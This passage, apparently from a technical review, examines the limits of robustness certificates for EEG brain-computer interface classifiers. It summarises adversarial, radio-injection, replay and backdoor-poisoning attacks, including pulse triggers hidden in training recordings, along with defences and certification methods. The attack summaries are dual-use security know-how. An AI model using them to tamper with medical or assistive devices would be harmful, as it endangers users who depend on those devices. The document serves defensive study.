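Physical constraints can also help the defender. A source on the scalp reaches neighboring electrodes in proportions that depend on the anatomy, so an attacker cannot set every channel independently. If a disturbance comes from three sources with fixed proportions, only 3,000 values can vary independently in a four-second trial, instead of 22,000. An ℓ2 certificate covers many patterns that such an attacker could not produce, so it may understate the classifier's robustness to the patterns the attacker can produce.

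These limits do not make EEGNet safe, however. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* models how signals spread over the scalp and reports a success rate of more than 50% against an EEGNet from a wearable device. In *SAGA*, Feng, Wang and Ding study attacks that change only small portions of the EEG data. Such a change can be large at the few samples it affects, whereas the ℓ2 certificate in the example above allows a change of only 5 microvolts at a single sample.

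In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) also produced false signals in the recording device itself, from a distance, using radio signals that the physical structure of the EEG equipment picked up. They attacked research-grade, open-source and consumer devices, and were able to make a speller type any character they wanted, crash a drone and produce false reports of meditative states. Such an attack needs no access to the data stream, and encrypting the stream would not stop it because the false signal enters before encryption.

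An attacker can intervene even earlier, by changing what the user sees. Upadhayay and Behzadan (*Adversarial Stimuli*, 2022) found in preliminary experiments that minor changes to visual stimuli significantly worsened motor imagery decoding for all participants (p = 0.0003), and more so under induced stress. The changed stimulus makes the brain produce a different signal instead of adding a perturbation to a recorded one, so there is no unaltered segment on which to center a certificate.

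### One disturbance, several decisions

Many systems classify overlapping segments. If segments last four seconds and a new one begins every half second, each sample belongs to eight segments. If the scaling is also fixed, segments share the same values where they overlap, so a disturbance of ℓ2 size 0.4 changes each segment by at most 0.4. Every segment with a certified radius of 0.5 therefore keeps its class.

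A limit on each segment allows a larger total change over a long recording, though. Fifteen non-overlapping segments fill one minute, so an attacker who changes each by 0.5 changes the whole minute by 0.5 × √15, or about 1.9.

Pooling decisions can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose a controller takes 15 votes, and 12 are for "left hand" and three for "right hand". An attacker must flip five votes to reverse the command. If the segments do not overlap, the smallest total change that could do this is at least

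√(r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄² + r₅²),

where r₁ to r₅ are the five smallest radii among the 12 winning votes. When all are 0.5, the pooled radius is 1.12, more than twice that of a single vote.

Overlap between segments can remove this benefit. One disturbance in a half-second stretch shared by eight segments might flip five votes at once, so the radii alone guarantee no more than 0.5. A designer who wants the protection that pooling can provide should use segments that don't overlap, although this makes commands slower.

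Averaging signals before classification, as P300 spellers do over repeated flashes, has a similar weakness. Averaging 15 repetitions reduces independent noise by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, but it does not reduce a pattern that is identical in every repetition, like the one in the spelling attack by Zhang and colleagues.

Processing with memory carries a disturbance into later segments even when the segments do not overlap. For live use, Chen and colleagues describe a version of alignment that updates the average covariance with each new segment:

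Rₙ₊₁ = (n · Rₙ + Xₙ₊₁Xₙ₊₁ᵀ) / (n + 1).

Suppose the first nine segments of a single-channel recording have the same power, and a loose cable gives the tenth segment ten times their amplitude. Alignment then shrinks the eleventh segment to 32% of the amplitude it would have had without the fault. If no further fault occurs, the hundredth segment is still at 71%. A certificate that treats R as fixed does not account for this effect.

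Feedback also makes later EEG depend on the classifier's earlier outputs, because a user who sees the wrong command reacts to it. Khilji and colleagues extend smoothing to a limited form of this problem, a finite sequence of steps in which each change may depend on what happened before, as long as the total energy of the changes stays within a set limit. In a BCI, the user's own reaction would count toward that limit and could easily exceed it.

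### Certificates shaped to the disturbance

A defender of certification can reply that the set of allowed changes need not be a ball, so a proof can cover the faults and attacks that matter, even if they are large.

Testing every case can prove whether a classifier is robust to lost electrodes. If software detects a detached electrode and sets its channel to zero, a 22-channel segment has only 22 versions with one channel missing and 231 with two missing. Running the classifier on all of them shows whether the class ever changes, and this takes little compute because EEGNet is small. Swapping any two channels also gives 231 versions. Losing any 11 channels gives 705,432, which is feasible to test for a few segments but not in a live system. The method fails if the loose electrode picks up interference instead of producing no signal.

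A change with one adjustable number, such as a gain that drifts between 0.5 and 1.5, traces a line through the space of inputs. Small, overlapping certificates can cover this line. On a full motor imagery trial with fixed scaling, changing the gain by 0.01 moves the input by 1.48. If every point along the line has a certified radius of at least 0.05, about 1,500 certificates cover the whole range. A formal verifier can instead treat the gain as its only input, which keeps the ranges far narrower than letting all 22,000 samples vary separately.

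Smoothing can randomize the gain instead of the samples. Li and colleagues used a similar approach for image transformations in 2021, adding noise to quantities such as brightness. For EEG, one could multiply the segment by random gains whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a class then wins at least 92% of the votes, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.405, or 0.70, in the logarithm of the gain. This covers every gain from one-half to double, which can change the segment by up to 148 in ℓ2 norm. The time-warping certificates in *Fortifying Time Series* also cover changes beyond a norm ball.

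Defending against an attacker who completely controls a few channels requires a different design. In 2020, Levine and Feizi addressed the comparable problem for images, in which an attacker can replace one patch with anything. Their classifier takes a vote over many views, each showing only a small part of the image, so the patch can affect only a limited number of votes.

An EEG version could divide 22 channels into 11 pairs and train a small classifier on each. An attacker who controls one channel can change only one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the vote is seven to four, no signal on any one channel, however large, can change the winner. Accuracy would fall, because classifying motor imagery depends on comparing many sites. Each pair would probably need one electrode from each side of the head.

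The guarantee would also require each pair to be processed separately. Subtracting the average of all channels or aligning with a full matrix R would spread the attacker's signal to every pair. If all channels share one reference electrode, an attacker who controls it can change all 11 votes.

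## Which attacks do these bounds not address?

The certificates discussed so far establish how far one segment can move before a trained classifier changes its predicted class. They protect the user only if nobody tampered with the training, the device runs the exact classifier that was certified, and the attacker can only add a bounded change to its input. An attacker who breaks any of these conditions can take control even though the proofs remain valid.

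### A pulse hidden in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier return the attacker's chosen class whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the trigger was a train of short rectangular pulses, which resembles ordinary electrical interference. Meng, Jiang and colleagues added the pulses to one person's recordings, labeled them all with the target class, and mixed them into other people's training data. Networks trained on this mixture classified test trials normally unless the trials contained the pulses.

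An attacker could plant such recordings by taking part in data collection or by publishing them as open data. Few developers would notice, because they rarely look at raw EEG and it is hard to judge by eye.

In their main experiments, Meng and colleagues added poisoned trials equal to 5% of the clean training set, and they also varied this rate. The last column gives a poisoning rate that was enough to reach the average success rate shown. An attack succeeded when adding the pulses to a test trial from another class made the classifier assign it to the attacker's class.

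| Task | People | Clean training trials | Poisoned trials at 5% | Forced class | Success at a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to error feedback | 16 | about 2,750 | about 137 | "good feedback" | 60% at 4% |
| Motor imagery, BCI Competition IV 2a | 9 | 4,032 | 202 | "right hand" | 60% at 4% |
| P300 | 8 | about 7,250 | about 363 | "target" | 80% at 1% |

Accuracy on trials without pulses hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker does not need to know when a trial starts. Pulses on a random 10% to 30% of the channels worked about as well as pulses on all of them. But Meng and colleagues added the pulses in software and left injection by electromagnetic interference to future work.

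In a 2020 preprint of the study, Meng, Huang and colleagues used a different motor imagery data set and poisoned about 10% of the training data. Against EEGNet, pulses at 50%, 100% and 150% of the signal's standard deviation succeeded on 14%, 56% and 87% of trials, respectively. When the network was trained on clean data, the same pulses succeeded on at most 5% of trials. A classical pipeline based on CSP was harder to attack, and the largest pulses succeeded on 38% of trials.

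Other triggers are harder to describe as a small addition to the signal. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* uses a spatial filter, which remixes the channels. In *Active Poisoning* (2024), the attacker poisons public recordings, which puts a backdoor in the model a user later builds from them. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of neurotechnology security, also describes poisoned EEG that looks normal and keeps its correct label.

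### Valid certificates on a poisoned network

In the 2023 motor imagery experiment, a trial has 5,632 inputs and the pulses occupy a tenth of them. With pulse amplitudes of 30% to 50% of the signal's standard deviation, the trigger has an ℓ2 norm of about 7 to 12. This estimate is rough because the amplitudes refer to the raw signal, and filtering and standardization change the scale. Even so, the norm is far above 0.95, the largest radius that smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify using 100,000 noisy copies. Pulses of the same height on only two channels would have a norm of about 2 to 4.

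A simple construction shows how certificates and a backdoor can coexist. Let u be the pulse pattern scaled to length 1, and let the poisoned network add

max(0, ⟨u, x⟩ − 4)

to the score for "right hand", where ⟨u, x⟩ is the inner product that measures how strongly the pattern is present. Suppose it equals 1 for a clean segment. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can raise it by at most ε, so the extra term stays at zero for every perturbation up to size 3. Within that distance, the poisoned network gives exactly the same scores as the clean one, and every certificate with a radius below 3 remains valid. A trigger of size 7 raises the inner product to 8 and adds 4 to the score, enough to overturn a margin of 1.5.

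Both networks would therefore have the same certified accuracy on clean test segments at any budget below 3. The triggered segment might even be certified for the class the attacker chose.

A certificate rules out small triggers, whatever happened during training. If a segment has a certified radius of 3, no trigger of size 2 can change its class. But known EEG triggers are too large for this to offer much protection.

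### What a poisoning certificate bounds

A proof can also cover changes to the training data. It treats training and classification as a single function and shows that the predicted class of a given segment stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a certain amount of the training set. Like a test-time certificate, it does not show that the prediction is correct, as Rosenfeld notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020).

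Rosenfeld's own method covers flipped training labels. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it certified 75% accuracy with 4% of the labels flipped, while an undefended network did worse than guessing at that level. The method would not cover the pulse attack, which adds altered recordings.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, cover examples that an attacker adds or deletes. They split the training set into separate parts by a fixed rule, train one network on each part and let the networks vote. One added example can affect only one part and therefore, like one channel in the vote over electrode pairs, only one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result therefore withstands about

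(n₁ − n₂) / 2

additions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. At least half of the MNIST test images withstood more than 500 insertions into a training set of 60,000. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding number was only nine.

EEG data sets are too small for this voting method to work well. Covering the 202 poisoned motor imagery trials would require a lead of at least 404 votes, and so at least 404 networks. Each network would have to learn four classes from about ten trials. With 100 networks, each would have about 42 trials, but even a unanimous vote would cover at most 50 added trials.

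Splitting the data by person might suit EEG better. Suppose eight networks are each trained on a different person's recordings, and the vote is six to two. An attacker who controls all of one person's recordings can change only one vote, so the winner still leads by at least five to three, however many trials are poisoned. This guarantee requires the developer to know who supplied each recording, and an attacker who poses as several people could defeat it. Accuracy would probably fall because each network would learn from one person and then have to classify others.

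*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these votes also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger works only when the training data are poisoned. In the preprint's results, the pulses mostly meet this condition, but the largest pulses moved 28% of trials for DeepCNN on the error feedback task even though the training data were clean.

Another approach limits the size of each change as well as the number of poisoned examples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each network on a small random sample of the training set, called a bag, and add noise to the training examples and the test input. Small bags help because many of them contain no poisoned examples. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, about 60% of bags of ten are clean, compared with fewer than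 1% of bags of 100.

On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea's method certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned. The attacker could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by an ℓ2 distance of 1. *RAB* (2020), an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set, could certify almost nothing beyond a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for their experiments, and training that many might be feasible with a network as small as EEGNet. But a distance of 1 is well below the estimated size of the EEG trigger, and certifying against larger changes would take more noise, which would make the EEG segments harder to learn from.

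Other methods leave the training procedure unchanged. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) computes a set containing all the weights that training could reach with poisoned data, much as a verifier bounds a network's possible outputs. It then uses this set to derive an upper bound on a backdoor's success rate. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and complete method, which can in principle decide every case.

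*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states that research on poisoning certificates is less developed than research on test-time ones. We know of no poisoning certificate that has been applied to an EEG classifier, though one may exist.

### The rest of the device

Even if the training data is clean, an attacker can target parts of a BCI other than the classifier. The table draws on the attack surfaces in Bagley and colleagues' review and adds what each means for a certificate.

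| Part of the system | What an attacker could alter | Consequence for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and firmware | Circuits or built-in software, possibly before the user receives the device | The device may not run the certified classifier |
| Electrodes and amplifier | The signal before it becomes digital | The certificate applies only if the change stays within the radius after processing |
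| Wireless link | Data in transit, which an attacker could replace with an older recording | The replacement can differ from the true segment by any amount |
| Cloud services | Stored recordings, or the model version that devices download | The certificate may belong to a different model |
| Applications and control software | The command sent after classification | The certificate ends at the predicted class |
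| The user | What the user perceives or decides | The brain produces a different signal |

Improving the classifier cannot close all of these gaps. In a replay attack, the attacker submits an earlier recording of genuine EEG from the right person, so the classifier may label it correctly and with a large certified radius. The only problem is that the recording is old, and detecting that requires a time stamp or counter that the attacker cannot forge.

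Classifiers also do not check whether their input came from a brain. In *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks*, Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto (2021) simulated attacks with noise and fake P300 signals and found that support vector machines, a common classifier in P300 systems, could not identify the attacks.

A robustness certificate applies only to the network that was certified, so it no longer holds if an attacker changes the weights. Bagley and colleagues describe hardware weaknesses that let one program alter values in another program's memory, which could include those weights. Cryptographically signed firmware and remote attestation, in which a device proves to its host what software it is running, can detect many substitutions. A manufacturer could also include a digital fingerprint of the weights, so the host could confirm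 that the certificate belongs to the installed network. These checks would not reveal a backdoor already in the approved network.

### Recalibration changes the classifier

EEG varies with fatigue, medication and electrode contact, so many BCIs need recalibration for each user or session. Recalibration changes the network's weights, so a proof about the old network does not cover the new one. A Lipschitz bound then has to be recalculated once, which takes little compute if it is a product of layer bounds. A formal verifier has to repeat its work on every segment. Randomized smoothing computes new votes for each segment anyway, but its published certified accuracy would describe the old network.

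Some old certificates may survive a small update. Suppose one can prove that recalibration changes no class score by more than 0.2 anywhere near a segment. The margin between two classes then shrinks by at most 0.4. With a margin of 1.5 and an old Lipschitz constant of 2, the certified radius falls from 0.53 to

(1.5 − 0.4) / (√2 × 2) ≈ 0.39.

The Lund group's local implication proofs for compressed networks could serve the same purpose, with the recalibrated network replacing the compressed one.

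Recalibration can also weaken a backdoor. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned networks on a tenth of the new user's trials, accuracy rose and the attack succeeded less often but still worked. Recalibration helps only if the user's own trials are trustworthy.

These bounds also don't address attacks through automatic retraining, in which altered segments can become training data. Each alteration may be within the certified radius and leave the current prediction unchanged, yet many of them together could move the decision boundary after retraining. Bagley and colleagues warn that developers may mistake this deliberate drift for natural variation in EEG. A developer can limit the risk by keeping the last approved model and testing each update on a fixed set of trusted recordings before installing it. This test would detect a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor with an unknown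 trigger.

### Privacy and availability

A certificate limits how much a prediction can change, but it does not stop someone from learning private information from the signal or the model. In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) recovered part of a person's PIN from EEG with high probability, although reliably recovering the whole PIN was difficult. EEG can also identify people, who cannot replace their brain activity after a leak as they could a password. Attackers may also be able to learn about the training recordings by querying the model.

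Robustness may even help an eavesdropper, because a classifier that infers private information and resists small perturbations would also resist small amounts of noise that a user adds for protection. Protecting privacy requires its own methods, such as encryption, collecting less data, and differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Bagley and colleagues also think complying with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is inadequate for neurotechnology, partly because compliance does not protect against attackers who reconstruct private data from permitted queries.

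A certificate also does not protect against attacks that stop the system from running. An attacker could jam the wireless link, use up shared computing capacity or lock the software with ransomware. A user who depends on a speller would then be unable to communicate, even if the classifier never made an error.

### From a certificate to a security argument

For an EEG-controlled wheelchair, for example, a complete argument would start with a threat model. The model might assume a nearby attacker who can interfere with the electrodes and the wireless link but cannot open the device, change its software or reach the training data. The manufacturer would have to justify each exclusion. For training data, that means recording where every file came from and using digital signatures to detect later changes.

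The headset would then number and authenticate every packet, so the wheelchair could reject forged, altered and replayed data. This protection works against changes of any size. Like encryption, it does not stop interference that enters before the amplifier.

A certificate could cover that remaining interference. In the earlier example, a radius of 0.5 at the classifier corresponded to an ℓ2 norm of 4.5 microvolts in the raw recording. The manufacturer would have to show that shielding and filtering keep any plausible interference below such a limit, and that the certificate holds for the whole chain from the raw signal to the command.

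The system has to detect when these assumptions fail, for instance when an electrode comes loose, the signal is implausibly strong or packets go missing. If a check fails or a segment has no certificate, the system needs a safe fallback. For example, the wheelchair could slow to a stop, then let the user steer by another means.

A safe fallback is harder to find for a seizure detector, where doing nothing could mean a missed seizure. The detector could warn a caregiver that monitoring has stopped, but the caregiver would soon start to ignore frequent warnings. An attacker might also trigger the fallback, so the argument has to include how long the user can manage without the system.

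### Should developers secure the device first?

Bagley and colleagues repeat an analogy from the book *Cryptography Engineering*, in which developers attach a bank vault door to a tent and argue about the door while ignoring the walls. Certified EEG classifiers are open to this criticism because an attacker who controls the data stream can replace the whole segment, a change far larger than any radius discussed here. Established cryptographic authentication blocks such replacements, and signed firmware and attestation protect the software. However, the review reports that commercial wearable BCIs often lack hardware roots of trust, secure boot, signed firmware and attestation.

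The argument for certificates is that a secure device can still run a fragile classifier. Interference can reach that classifier because, as Bagley and colleagues point out, heavy shielding is impractical for wearables and filters work less well against interference designed to end up in the EEG band. Loose contacts and electrical noise also cause errors, even without an attacker. Making the classifier less sensitive to these disturbances is worthwhile even if the proof covers only some of them.

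A manufacturer with a limited budget should start with authentication and signed firmware, because they address attacks of any size, whereas a certificate covers only changes within its radius. Investing more in certification makes sense once the certified radius, converted to microvolts, approaches the interference that remains after shielding and filtering. A basic check that compares a Lipschitz bound with each segment's margin takes so little effort that the manufacturer need not wait to run it.
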